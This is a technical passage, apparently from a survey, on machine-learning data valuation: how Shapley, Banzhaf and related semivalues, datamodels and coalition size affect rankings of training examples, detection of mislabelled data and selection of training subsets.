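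If the error in each utility is instead limited separately, every semivalue preserves the order of all τ-distinguishable pairs as long as every error is smaller than τ/2. This is because the difference between two examples' scores is a weighted average of the comparisons U(S with i) − U(S with j), and errors below τ/2 can change each comparison by less than τ.

Data Banzhaf has an advantage if the noise is random and independent. Suppose someone trains one model on every possible coalition from a set of ten examples, and each utility has noise with a standard deviation of σ. The noise in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 1.41σ for LOO, 0.24σ for Data Shapley and 0.09σ for Data Banzhaf. But the margin covers the worst possible noise, and Wang and Jia acknowledge that this may be too strict when the source of the noise is known. They chose it because training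 noise is difficult to describe mathematically, even for a regression with one input, and because software bugs, hardware faults or attacks can also make utilities wrong.

Another difficulty is that the same τ has to hold at every coalition size. *Local Shapley* gives a standard result that, for a broad class of models trained with a penalty on large parameters, one example's effect on utility shrinks at least as fast as 1/k as the coalition size k grows. Differences between examples' effects shrink too, so τ can be no larger than the small difference that remains in the largest coalitions.

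This alone doesn't overturn the result. Suppose i's advantage over j is d/k, where k is the size of the coalition after one of them joins. With ten examples, the same calculation gives margins of 0.11d for LOO, 1.8d for Data Shapley and 3.5d for Data Banzhaf. Data Banzhaf's margin is still the largest, but it is now 1.9 times Data Shapley's, down from 2.7 times.

The assumption also excludes the pairs for which the choice of coalition size matters most. If i is ahead of j at every size, every semivalue ranks i above j in the absence of noise. In the four-example dataset, however, A is ahead of D at the smallest coalition size and D is ahead at the next, as calculated earlier. No positive τ fits this pattern, so the theorem can't be used to decide whether A or D should rank first.

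When the number of trainings is limited, half the data may not even be the best coalition size for overcoming noise. If each example is included with probability p, comparing the m coalitions with and without an example gives a standard error of about σ/√(m · p(1−p)), where σ is now the standard deviation of utility between coalitions. This error is smallest at p = 1/2, but the effect may be much larger at other values of p. For an example with nineteen duplicates, the effect is proportional to (1−p)¹⁹, and the ratio of effect to error is highest at p = 2.5%. If σ were the same for all coalition sizes, that ratio would be about 100,000 times as high as at p = 1/2. σ is often larger for small coalitions, but seldom by a factor close to 100,000. For five examples that are useful only together, the ratio is highest at p = 90%.

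### Weighted Banzhaf values

Li and Yu still include each point by an independent coin toss, but they allow inclusion probabilities p other than 1/2, which gives scores called weighted Banzhaf values. Wang and Jia had presented the estimator that reuses every model as unique to Data Banzhaf, but Li and Yu showed that it works for every p strictly between 0 and 1, because the tosses are independent whatever the value of p.

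They also replace worst-case noise with a model of how noise varies across coalitions. Each example has two random numbers, one for when it is absent from the coalition and one for when it is present. The noise in a coalition's utility is the product of the applicable numbers from all n examples. The first number has variance a, the second has variance b, and their covariance is c. The noise for a coalition of s members then has variance bˢ · aⁿ⁻ˢ, so larger coalitions are less noisy if b is smaller than a.

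Li and Yu proved that, when c is smaller than both a and b, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with

p = (a − c) / (a + b − 2c)

"Most robust" here means that the scores of all examples together vary as little as possible under the worst-case noise with these variances. The formula gives p = 1/2 if a = b, in agreement with Wang and Jia, and a higher p if large coalitions are less noisy.

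In their experiments, the p that gave the most consistent rankings differed between datasets, and so did the p that was best at finding wrong labels. They conclude that no single p is best everywhere. They suggest training repeatedly on the same coalitions, fitting a, b and c to the variation in the results, and using the p that the formula gives.

For large datasets, p may be hard to set correctly. With 1,000 examples, a = 1 and b = 0.999, the noise variance falls by about 63% between the empty coalition and the full dataset. If the noise is independent between coalitions, c is 0 and the best p is almost exactly 1/2. If coalitions that differ by one example have very similar noise, c might be 0.998, which gives p = 0.67, or 0.9985, which gives p = 0.75. An error in the fourth decimal place of c can change the recommended coalition size by dozens of examples.

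The formula also accounts only for noise, not for the size of the effects. Each of twenty duplicates has almost no effect at p = 1/2, but the formula still selects that value if a = b.

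## The case for fitting coalition size to the question

No single inclusion probability suits every prediction, since one prediction may depend on three training examples and another on three thousand. Some researchers therefore choose the coalition size to fit their question instead of looking for a single best size.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, try to predict what a neural network would do after training on any given part of its data. They take one target at a time, such as a test photograph, and proceed as follows:

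1. Choose a fraction α and draw many random subsets, each containing exactly that fraction of the training data.
2. Train a network from scratch on each subset and record its margin on the target. The margin is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class, so it is positive when the network is right.
3. Fit a linear model, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin from the list of examples in the subset.

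The fit chooses one weight wᵢ per training example, plus a constant, to minimise

average over subsets of (predicted margin − actual margin)² + λ · Σ|wᵢ|

where the predicted margin is the constant plus the weights of the examples in the subset. The last term, known as a lasso penalty, sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that most of the training data has little to do with any one target. Held-out subsets determine the strength λ of the penalty for each target.

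For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks at α = 50% and 1.5 million at α = 10%, and used the same networks for all targets. On new random subsets, the predicted margins had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the actual ones, and the relationship also held within single targets. The correlation was still 0.96 when they removed between 10 and 1,280 images chosen for their likely effect on a target instead of at random. They also estimated that, for about half of the test photographs they examined, deleting 250 or fewer well-chosen training images would make the network misclassify the photograph.

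A datamodel's weights are closely related to semivalues. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved that if each example enters the subset independently with probability p, the best linear fit without a penalty gives each example a weight equal to its average marginal contribution at p. A datamodel is therefore roughly a set of weighted Banzhaf values for a single test case, and α = 50% corresponds to Data Banzhaf.

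### Typical and atypical images

Ilyas and colleagues explain the role of α with two kinds of photographs. The first is typical, such as a plane against a blue sky. If α is large, almost every subset contains plenty of similar planes, so the margin hardly varies and each plane gets almost no weight, even though the planes matter a lot as a group. With a smaller α, some subsets lack most of the group, so the margin drops and the fit divides the drop among the missing planes.

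An atypical photograph may be classified correctly only because of a few training images. If α, the fraction of the training set in each coalition, is small, these images are usually missing along with many others, and the fitted weights don't identify which absences mattered. With a large α, the network usually classifies the photograph correctly and fails mainly when one of those few images is missing, so they receive the weight.

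Suppose, in the r-of-g model, that the plane needs any 10 of 100 similar photographs and the unusual image needs all of a group of 3. At p = 10%, each of the 100 photographs raises the chance of a correct answer on the plane by 13 percentage points, while each of the 3 images raises the chance on the unusual image by 1 point. At p = 50%, each of the 100 photographs adds practically nothing, and each of the 3 images adds 25 points.

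Ilyas and colleagues found such differences in real data. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, the datamodel with α = 10% gave its largest weights to a set of near-duplicates that the datamodel with α = 50% missed. For other photographs it was the other way round.

They also illustrate the effect with points on a plane and a nearest-neighbour classifier. If the classifier copies the label of the single nearest training example, the j-th nearest can decide the answer only when all j − 1 nearer ones are absent. The chance of this is about (1−α)^(j−1):

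| Training example | α = 10% | α = 50% | α = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd nearest | 90% | 50% | 25% |
| 5th nearest | 66% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 20th nearest | 14% | 0.0002% | practically 0 |

In their plot, a large α gives weight only to the points closest to the target, while a small α spreads the weight over a wide neighbourhood, which shows the general layout of the classes but blurs local detail.

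Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea more precisely in a simulation with 125 training examples and 150 yes-or-no features. Some features were present in 10% of examples and others in up to 50%. They fitted linear regressions to a million random subsets and used the results to predict the effect of deleting every example with a given feature. Predictions were best at high α for rare features and at lower α for common ones.

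The best α may depend partly on how much data is left after the deletion, as well as the size of the group. Deleting every example with a common feature removes half of the data, so the question concerns training sets between 50% and 100% of the full size. Deleting a rare feature's examples leaves 90%. Ilyas and colleagues say they lack a clear theory of how α works.

Small subsets also produce worse models. At α = 10%, the CIFAR-10 networks classified 71.6% of test photographs correctly, compared with 93.0% for networks trained on the full training set.

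### Approaching leave-one-out with shared models

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) asked whether networks have to memorise unusual training examples to do well on unusual test cases. They needed large coalitions, but measuring this with LOO would have taken millions of trainings.

Instead, they trained t networks on random subsets of m examples and, as in the Data Banzhaf estimator, compared the networks trained with each example to those trained without it. The utility is the share of correct answers on a test case. If p is the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n, the mean squared error is at most

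1/(pt) + 1/((1−p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

The last term is negligible when t is in the thousands. The rest is smallest for half-size subsets, because half of the networks are then trained with any given example and half without it. But larger subsets give scores closer to true LOO. Feldman and Zhang chose subsets of 70% of the data, which raises the bound on the typical error by only 9% compared with half-size subsets. Subsets of 90% would raise it by 67%.

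Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, and found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which had only one such training image. When they removed these pairs' training images from the full dataset, test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and almost all of the loss was on the 888 test images. So the scores from 70% subsets correctly indicated where deleting images from the full dataset would reduce accuracy.

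However, the number of test images with a single influential partner depends partly on the subset size. Suppose any one of three training images is enough for the model to classify a test image correctly. Each of the three then matters only when the other two are absent, which happens 9% of the time with 70% subsets and 25% of the time with 50% subsets. The 15-point threshold would exclude all three in the first case and none in the second.

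The half-size version of Feldman and Zhang's score is much closer to Data Banzhaf than to the Shapley value, to which they compare it. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, with enough half-size subsets, the score also matches a rescaled datamodel that predicts whether an answer is right or wrong and has no lasso penalty.

When all subsets have exactly the same size, an example can be present only if it takes another's place, so the expected scores for any one test case add up to zero. This hardly affects the search for large influences, but it makes the scores unsuitable for dividing up a total gain. Deciding whether to include each example by an independent coin toss avoids the problem.

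### Averaging when the scale is unknown

In the poisoning experiment by Lin and colleagues mentioned above, the attacker put 50 images with a false label and a small added mark among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. These planted images mattered only in subsets with about 10% to 50% of the data, so subsets of 70% would have revealed almost nothing about their effect.

Lin and colleagues draw a new inclusion probability p for each subset from a grid of values, then include each example with probability p, so that the subsets cover whatever range of sizes matters. They call an example's marginal contribution, averaged over subsets drawn this way, its average marginal effect. They argue that the single inclusion probability Feldman and Zhang use can't explain every kind of prediction.

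They estimate all the effects at once with a regression. Because p varies, simply recording each example as present or absent would mix its effect with the benefit of having more data. Lin and colleagues use these values instead:

- 1/(√v · p) if the example is in the subset
- −1/(√v · (1−p)) if it is not

Here v is the average of 1/(p(1−p)) over the grid. An example's expected value is zero at every p, because p · 1/p − (1−p) · 1/(1−p) = 0, so the average value doesn't change with subset size. Dividing the values by √v gives them a variance of one, and multiplying an example's regression coefficient by √v recovers its average marginal effect. If the grid is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, v is about 5.2, and a present example counts as 2.19 at p = 20% and 0.55 at p = 80%.

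The regression also has a lasso penalty, so if only k of the N training examples have an effect, the number of trainings needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to k log N, instead of N or more. With about 12,500 networks trained from scratch, Lin and colleagues found 54% of the 50 planted images, and 97% of the images they flagged were planted. They found 87% of the planted images with about 18,700 networks that started from the fully trained model, which makes each training shorter. LOO would have taken 50,001 trainings, and the effects it measured would have been close to zero.

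The regression also includes an imitation of each example to limit false alarms. The imitation has the same inclusion probabilities as the example but never enters the training data, so it can get a nonzero coefficient only by chance. Comparing real examples with their imitations shows how large a coefficient must be to be convincing.

The savings depend on k being small. If 5,000 of the 50,000 images had an effect, k log₂ N would be about 78,000, more than the number of images. The method suits planted images because there are so few of them, but it would not suit a typical plane image supported by thousands of others.

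The method can't estimate Shapley values exactly either. Doing so requires p to be uniform between 0 and 1, which makes v infinite, so Lin and colleagues leave out a margin ε at each end of that range. If utility lies between 0 and 1 and adding data never lowers it, the square root of the summed squared changes in the scores is at most 4ε + 2√(2ε), or 0.32 for ε = 1%. That is a weak guarantee, because the Shapley values add up to at most 1.

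Averaging over sizes is also inefficient. If p is uniform between 1% and 99%, only about 41% of the networks fall in the range where the planted images matter. Someone interested in a single prediction could first train a few dozen networks on coalitions of different sizes, find the useful range, and then use only sizes within it. This is less practical for many predictions, since the useful range may differ from one to the next.

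### What a linear fit leaves out

Saunshi and colleagues explain datamodels with harmonic analysis, which breaks a complicated function into simple, uncorrelated parts. Here the function is the network's output, and its parts are a constant, a term for each example, a term for each pair, and so on up to the whole dataset. The best linear fit consists of the constant and the single-example terms, and its error is the combined size of the remaining terms.

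These parts depend on p. Suppose the output is 1 if examples A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. Let a and b be 1 when the respective example is present and 0 when it is absent. The output is then

ab = p² + p(a−p) + p(b−p) + (a−p)(b−p)

Suppose each example is included in a subset independently with probability p. If the output requires both A and B, a linear fit gives each a weight of p and misses their interaction. The missed part accounts for a share (1−p)/(1+p) of the output's variance, which is 82% at p = 10% but only 5% at p = 90%. If either example alone is enough, the share is p/(2−p), which is 5% at p = 10% and 82% at p = 90%. A linear fit therefore captures redundancy better with small subsets and complementarity better with large ones.

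To explain why linear fits work well for real networks, Saunshi and colleagues use noise stability. Take a random subset, keep each example's status (present or absent) with probability ρ and redraw it otherwise. Let h be the average product of the two subsets' outputs, divided by the average squared output. The share that a linear fit misses is at most

(1 − h) / (1 − ρ²)

If the output changes little even when most of the subset is redrawn, h is close to 1 and the linear fit must be good. Saunshi and colleagues estimated that the fit missed less than 10% for almost half of 1,000 test images. But this is a share of the average squared output, which includes the constant term. If a photograph has an average margin of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the missed share can't exceed 4%, even if the fit explains none of the variation between subsets. This may be why the fit looked best for images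 that the networks classified confidently, whether rightly or wrongly. Ilyas and colleagues' tests on new subsets are stronger evidence.

The choice of output also affects whether the effects of single deletions add up to the effect of deleting the whole group. Suppose ten training images support a prediction, and each adds 1 to the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of a wrong answer). The log-odds are −5 with none of the ten and 5 with all of them. Deleting one image from the full set lowers the probability of a correct answer from 99.3% to 98.2%, or 1.1 percentage points. Deleting all ten lowers it by 98.7 points, almost nine times the sum of the single deletions. In log-odds, each single deletion lowers the output by 1, and deleting all ten lowers it by 10.

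In this example, every coalition size gives the same scores for log-odds, and the choice of p matters only for probabilities or right-or-wrong answers. Ilyas and colleagues fit linear models to margins, which are similar to log-odds, and Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this similarity may help explain why the fits work. Some disagreements between coalition sizes may therefore come from utilities that level off. This doesn't explain all of them, since datamodels with different α found different images even with margins.

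The lasso penalty can hide a large group's influence. When each example enters a subset independently with probability p, the penalty reduces the size of every weight by λ/(2p(1−p)) and sets any smaller weight to zero. The same λ therefore removes weights almost three times as large at p = 10% as at p = 50%. With small subsets, a large group's influence shows up as a small weight on each of its many members, and a strong penalty can remove those weights.

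### Who chooses the size?

One objection to an adjustable coalition size is that the ranking then depends on who sets it. In the four-example dataset, A ranks above D when p is below 5/12 and below D when p is between 5/12 and 1, so a small change in p near 5/12 can reverse their order.

On this view, the right coalition size depends on how the score will be used. Someone who has to delete a record from a finished model needs coalitions close to the size of the full dataset, whereas someone looking for the group of training examples behind a prediction needs subsets that leave out most of that group. People can also test their choice of α, the fraction of the training data in each subset. Ilyas and colleagues report that each α predicts the effects of some kinds of deletions better than others. They used 50% to predict the effects of deletions from CIFAR-10, 75% for a set of satellite images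 and 20% to sort photographs into clusters. This approach works when there is an outcome to check the scores against. Retraining can show which α best predicts the effect of a deletion, but it can't show which α divides a reward fairly.

Even where such tests are possible, researchers often use one coalition size by convention. The standard test of attribution methods is the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well a method's predictions correlate with the outputs of networks retrained on random subsets. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) defines the score for subsets that are all the same fixed fraction of the training data. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) and *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) both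 set that fraction to one half. Influence functions approximate the effect of a small change to the full dataset, so a test on half-size subsets measures their accuracy on a different question.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, varied the amount of data in such tests on CIFAR-10. Their method estimates influence from how the losses on different examples vary together under random changes to the trained parameters. On smaller datasets, it did slightly better than EK-FAC, a leading approximation to influence functions. On larger ones it did slightly worse, though that difference was within the margin of error. Which method does better may therefore depend on the size of the dataset used in the test.

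Training noise makes results at different fractions hard to compare. Vary and colleagues show that when R training runs are averaged per subset, this noise lowers the true correlation by a factor of √(1 + λ/R), where λ here is the variance of the training noise divided by the variance between subsets. They measured a ratio of 3.43 on CIFAR-10, at which a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.39 with five runs. Subsets of 90% differ less from one another than half-size subsets do. If the measured ratio applies to half-size subsets, and effects and noise stay the same, the ratio at 90% is about 9.5 and the same correlation appears as 0.29. Their correction for this noise reproduces the usual five-run results with two to five times fewer trainings, which could free enough compute for tests at several fractions.

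Another option is to estimate how each example's contribution changes with size. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, found that an example's average contribution to a coalition of k others is roughly

c / k^γ

where c and γ differ between examples, and γ is often between 1 and 1.5. Suppose one example has ten times the c of another, but a γ of 1.5 instead of 1. It is worth more in coalitions of fewer than 100 and less in larger ones. Across three datasets and three kinds of simple models, the formula explained more than 90% of the variation in average contributions. About 100 sampled contributions per example were enough for good estimates.

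With c and γ for every example, a buyer could calculate scores for any coalition size without training more models. But the formula assumes that contributions shrink steadily and never change sign, so it can't describe examples that are useful only together, whose contributions grow with the coalition, or an example that helps as starting data but hurts when added to existing data.

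## Evidence from finding mislabelled data under training noise

Researchers can test how well data values identify wrong labels by changing some labels at random, scoring all the examples and checking whether the changed ones get the lowest scores. Several teams have used this test to find which coalition sizes best separate mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones. The two main experiments date from the early 2020s and used small models with at most 2,000 training examples.

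### Logistic regression with 200 examples

Kwon and Zou took 200 training examples from each of 15 datasets and flipped 10% of the labels. They used logistic regression, which produces the same classifier every time it trains on the same data, so their experiment had no training noise. They divided the scores into a low and a high cluster and flagged as mislabelled every example that scored at or below the mean of the low cluster.

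They graded the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples whose labels really are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong labels that the rule flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 of the 200 labels are wrong and the rule flags ten examples, nine of them correctly. Precision is then 90%, recall is 45% and F1 is 0.6. The averages over 15 datasets and 50 repetitions were:

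| Score | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Coalitions of one other example only | 0.442 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 |
| Data Shapley | 0.411 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.259 |
| Beta(1,16) | 0.228 |
| LOO | 0.178 |

Flagging all 200 examples would give an F1 of 0.18, so LOO was useless here. The better scores performed more strongly than their F1 suggests, because the clustering rule limits how high F1 can go. Even if the low cluster contained exactly the 20 wrong labels, about half of them would probably lie above its mean and go unflagged, giving an F1 of about 0.67. The highest average on any single dataset was 0.659.

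The low figures for LOO and Beta(1,16) fit Kwon and Zou's theory that an example's effect is harder to distinguish from noise in large coalitions. Ties probably hurt LOO as well, since accuracy on 200 validation cases changes only in steps of half a percentage point. Kwon and Zou also flipped 10% of the validation labels, so a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of 0.1 + 0.8a on average, which shrinks every difference between models by a fifth.

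F1 peaks for small coalitions, but not for the smallest, which contain only one other example. Training on these often fails because one class is missing, and the other example is mislabelled 10% of the time, with no correct examples to offset it. Both problems are much rarer with Beta(16,1), whose coalitions contain about 12 other examples on average. Still, the smallest coalitions did best on two datasets, and their average F1 was higher than Data Shapley's.

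Real labelling mistakes are harder to find than random ones. Kwon and Zou also tested the scores on CIFAR-100 photographs, using ten pairs of classes that are easy to confuse, such as willows and maples. Beta(16,1) again did best, but its average F1 was only 0.225. On the three pairs with the most errors it reached 0.307, compared with 0.273 for a specialised detector that uses a classifier's uncertainty.

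### Rankings that change from run to run

Neural networks add training noise, which was Wang and Jia's main concern. They flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a small network on many subsets, five times per subset with different random seeds. This gave them five versions of every score. They reported these average rank correlations between versions:

| Score | Correlation between runs |
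|---|---|
| LOO | 0.001 |
| Data Shapley | 0.038 |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.856 |

The LOO and Shapley rankings were practically random, judging by the correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings. With either score, for any k up to 50, fewer than 10% of the images that should make up the top or bottom k% stayed there in all five runs.

The gap between Shapley and Banzhaf comes partly from their estimators, as Wang and Jia acknowledge. Each method sampled 50,000 subsets. Permutation sampling spreads these over 2,000 images, so each Shapley score averages about 25 marginal contributions. The Banzhaf estimator uses all 50,000 utilities for every image. Training noise with standard deviation σ therefore adds an error with standard deviation of about 0.28σ to each Shapley score, but only 0.009σ to each Banzhaf score. The true differences between Banzhaf values may also be smaller than those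 between Shapley values, but probably not 30 times smaller.

The five versions also used the same subsets. An image that happened to be in unusually good subsets therefore got too high a Banzhaf score in all five, and this shared error makes the rankings look more consistent. If utility varied as much between subsets as between seeds, the shared subsets alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5, even if every image had the same value. Drawing new subsets for each run would have been a stricter test.

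### Label detection with neural networks

Wang and Jia then tested label detection on 13 datasets, again with 10% of the labels wrong. They flagged the lowest-scoring 10% of examples. Since they flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, precision and recall are equal, and F1 is the share of wrong labels found. Random guessing would find 10%.

Data Banzhaf ranked first on only six of the 13 datasets. Data Shapley and Beta(4,1) ranked first on three each, and LOO ranked first on one, where no method did much better than guessing. On some datasets, Banzhaf did much worse than Shapley. On Fraud, a set of card transactions, Shapley found 65% of the wrong labels and Banzhaf found 47%. On Wind, Shapley found 57% and Banzhaf found 36%. Averaged over all 13 datasets, Shapley's F1 was 0.348 and Banzhaf's was 0.329.

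Banzhaf did better on the four largest datasets, with an average of 0.19 against 0.13 for both Shapley and LOO. The estimators may again explain the difference. Wang and Jia used 100,000 samples for each dataset, which is enough for 500 random orders of 200 examples but only 50 orders of 2,000. They left out Beta Shapley for these four datasets because their calculation was numerically unstable. The weights are easy to compute at that size with the step-by-step formula given earlier, so a comparison would have been possible.

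The other nine datasets also appear in Kwon and Zou's study, and both teams used 200 training examples from each. The average F1 scores on these nine were:

| Score | Logistic regression (Kwon and Zou) | Neural networks (Wang and Jia) |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Data Shapley | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Data Banzhaf | not tested | 0.39 |
| LOO | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The columns use different detection rules, so only the order within each column is meaningful. LOO is last in both, but Beta(16,1) falls from first to fourth. Beta(1,4) also did badly with neural networks, finding 12% to 22% of the wrong labels on eight of the nine datasets. On the ninth, 2DPlanes, the published results for Beta(1,4) and Beta(1,16) are identical to those for Beta(4,1) and Beta(16,1), including the standard errors, which looks like a copying error.

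In a later experiment, *Data value estimation on private gradients* (2024) added random noise to the training gradients to protect the privacy of the data. LOO was again worse at finding wrong labels than semivalues that use many different coalitions.

### Why the two studies favour different weights

Training noise probably explains part of the difference. A network trained on a dozen examples can turn out very differently from one run to the next, and Beta(16,1) depends on coalitions that small. Data Shapley spreads its weight over all coalition sizes, so noise in the smallest ones affects it less.

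The amount of sampling may matter as much. Kwon and Zou kept drawing coalitions until their estimates passed a strict convergence check, while Wang and Jia stopped after a fixed number. With 200 examples, Wang and Jia's limit allows at most 500 marginal contributions per example, spread evenly over all coalition sizes. Half of Beta(16,1)'s weight falls on the smallest 4% of sizes, so only about 20 noisy measurements determine half of each score. Drawing more small coalitions would have tested the weights more fairly.

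The detection rules differ too. Wang and Jia's rule depends only on the ranking, but it assumes the user knows how many labels are wrong. Kwon and Zou's rule doesn't need that number, but it depends on the distances between scores. A few extremely low scores can pull down the mean of the low cluster, and the rule then flags very few examples even when the ranking is good.

Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024) provide evidence in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation* that training noise isn't the whole explanation. They used logistic regression, as Kwon and Zou did, but Beta(16,1) did much worse than Data Shapley at finding wrong labels. They ran this test on nine datasets, most with 500 training examples, after making 20% of the labels wrong. Each Beta Shapley score came from a little over 500 marginal contributions, so here too about 20 of them supplied half the weight. They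 suspected that their sampling budget was too small for most of the methods, because the rankings were unstable even though the model was deterministic.

Their main aim was to reproduce results for class-wise Shapley values, which change the utility as well as the weights. A photograph of a dog with the label "cat" might raise a model's overall accuracy while making it worse at recognising cats. The class-wise method therefore scores an example mainly by its effect on validation cases with the same label, using the utility

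U = a · e^b

where a is the number of correct predictions for that class and b the number for all other classes, each divided by the total number of validation cases.

In the detailed results, Data Shapley matched or beat the class-wise method on most datasets, although the paper's summary recommends the class-wise method for finding wrong labels. The class-wise method did clearly better on two datasets in which some classes were much rarer than others. Several datasets had many examples that helped overall accuracy but harmed their own class, but the class-wise method's performance had no clear relation to how common these examples were.

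Data Banzhaf was poor at finding wrong labels, though on eight of the nine datasets it was the best method for finding the examples whose removal did the most damage. It used only 5,000 trainings per dataset, about a hundredth as many as the Shapley methods, but a more compute-intensive way of estimating it did no better. Semmler and de Benito Delgado guess that wrong labels are too rare in small coalitions and have too little effect in large ones. Dilution alone could explain the result, because a random half of 500 examples already contains about 50 wrong labels, so one more makes little difference.

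*Losing is for Cherishing* (2025) found a similar split between tasks. It introduces a faster version of Data Shapley based on machine unlearning, which removes an example's influence from a trained model. The score did well in tests of deleting the most and least valuable data, but less well at finding flipped labels.

### Stable rankings can be wrong

A stable score avoids one source of error, but it can still consistently measure the wrong thing. Ranking examples by file name would be perfectly stable but would give no information about their labels. LOO comes close to this in Kwon and Zou's experiment, where it did worst even though repeating the calculation on the same data gives exactly the same ranking. The ranking doesn't change because logistic regression is deterministic and LOO needs no random coalitions.

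*CAVA* (2026) describes an extreme case in which each label is supposed to name a class that the image does not belong to, so a label is wrong if it names the true class. A version of Data Shapley for nearest-neighbour classifiers gives high scores to examples whose labels match those of similar validation images. This method ranked the wrong labels as the most valuable data on every dataset, and averaging over more runs would not have helped.

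Semmler and de Benito Delgado call stability necessary but not sufficient for good results, but their own experiment suggests that it isn't necessary for detecting wrong labels. None of the examples that Data Shapley ranked highest stayed at the top in all 20 runs, yet Data Shapley was among the best methods for finding wrong labels. Detection depends on the bottom of the ranking, and can succeed if most mislabelled examples end up there, even if their order changes between runs.

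Not every wrong label is harmful. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* compares two utilities for a classifier in which similar training examples vote on the answer. One is the share of votes for the correct label, and the other is whether the majority is right. The first is better for finding the most wrong labels, because every wrong vote lowers it. The second identifies the examples that change predictions, and correcting those raised accuracy significantly. Someone with time to check only a few examples might prefer the second, even though it gets a lower F1 for detecting wrong labels.

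### How the choice of utility changes the ranking

Tamine and colleagues measured how much rankings depend on the utility when everything else stays the same. They used logistic regression on 100 training examples from each of eight datasets, with the same random coalitions for every utility. One utility was F1, which here measures how well the classifier itself finds the positive class, such as fraudulent transactions. Another was log-loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answers. The table gives Kendall correlations between the ranking by accuracy and the ranking by another utility.

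| Dataset | Shapley: accuracy and F1 | Banzhaf: accuracy and F1 | Shapley: accuracy and log-loss | Banzhaf: accuracy and log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
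| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

On the Credit data, switching from accuracy to F1 reversed the order of about 74% of all pairs of examples in the Shapley ranking (a Kendall correlation of −0.47), but only about 7% in the Banzhaf ranking. Beta(4,1) behaved much like Shapley. Banzhaf was more consistent on every dataset except Pol.

Tamine and colleagues explain this with two quantities. Let λ be the share of test cases that are positive and that the model correctly calls positive, let γ be the share that it calls positive, rightly or wrongly, and let π be the share that really are positive. Then

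accuracy = 1 − π − γ + 2λ

F1 = 2λ / (π + γ)

Each training example has one score for its effect on λ and another for its effect on γ. Scores for accuracy, F1 and similar measures are approximately weighted sums of these two. If the two scores are nearly proportional across examples, most such measures rank the examples in the same order or in exactly the reverse order. On the Titanic data, the two effects were most closely aligned in medium-sized coalitions, which receive nearly all of Banzhaf's weight. On the Breast data, they were aligned at every size, so the choice of weights for different coalition sizes hardly mattered.

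The formulas also show that accuracy and F1 can rank two models differently only if γ differs between the models. Tamine and colleagues set each model's cutoff so that γ matched the share of positive labels in its training data. If they recalculated that share for each coalition, it would have varied much more among small coalitions than among random halves. Part of Banzhaf's consistency may therefore come from how the cutoff was set.

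The advantage disappears with log-loss. Across the eight datasets, the average correlation between the accuracy and log-loss rankings is about 0.04 for Banzhaf and 0.03 for Shapley. Some disagreement is reasonable, since log-loss also reflects the model's confidence, but the results give no obvious choice of utility for finding wrong labels.

One practical solution is to deliberately flip a few labels in one's own dataset and see which combination of weights and utility finds them. The test should also vary the model's training settings, because *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) stresses that detection depends heavily on how well they are tuned. The test would still favour methods that find random errors well, and Kwon and Zou's results on CIFAR-100 suggest that people's real mistakes are much harder to find.

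## Evidence from choosing a smaller training set

Finding wrong labels depends on the bottom of the ranking. Choosing data to train on depends on the top, and the chosen examples also have to work well together. The usual method is to score every example once and keep the k with the highest scores. For the four-example dataset from the first section, it gives these accuracies (in per cent):

| Examples kept | Best possible | Data Shapley or Beta(16,1) | Data Banzhaf or Beta(1,16) | Random choice |
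|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 81 | 71 | 78.5 |
| 2 | 95 | 88 | 95 | 91.5 |

Data Shapley ranks the interchangeable examples A, B and C above D, so when keeping two examples it picks two interchangeable ones, which do worse than a random pair on average. Data Banzhaf ranks D first, which is right when keeping two examples but wrong when keeping one. LOO scores all four at zero, so using it is the same as choosing at random. The best order is A, then D, but no semivalue gives that order because A, B and C always get the same score, so D ranks above all three, below all three or level with them.

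### Early experiments

Kwon and Zou used scores in a gentler way. They drew 25% of the training data at random, giving higher-scoring examples a better chance and leaving out those with negative scores, and trained a logistic regression on the sample. The average accuracies over 15 datasets were:

| Score | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 0.757 |
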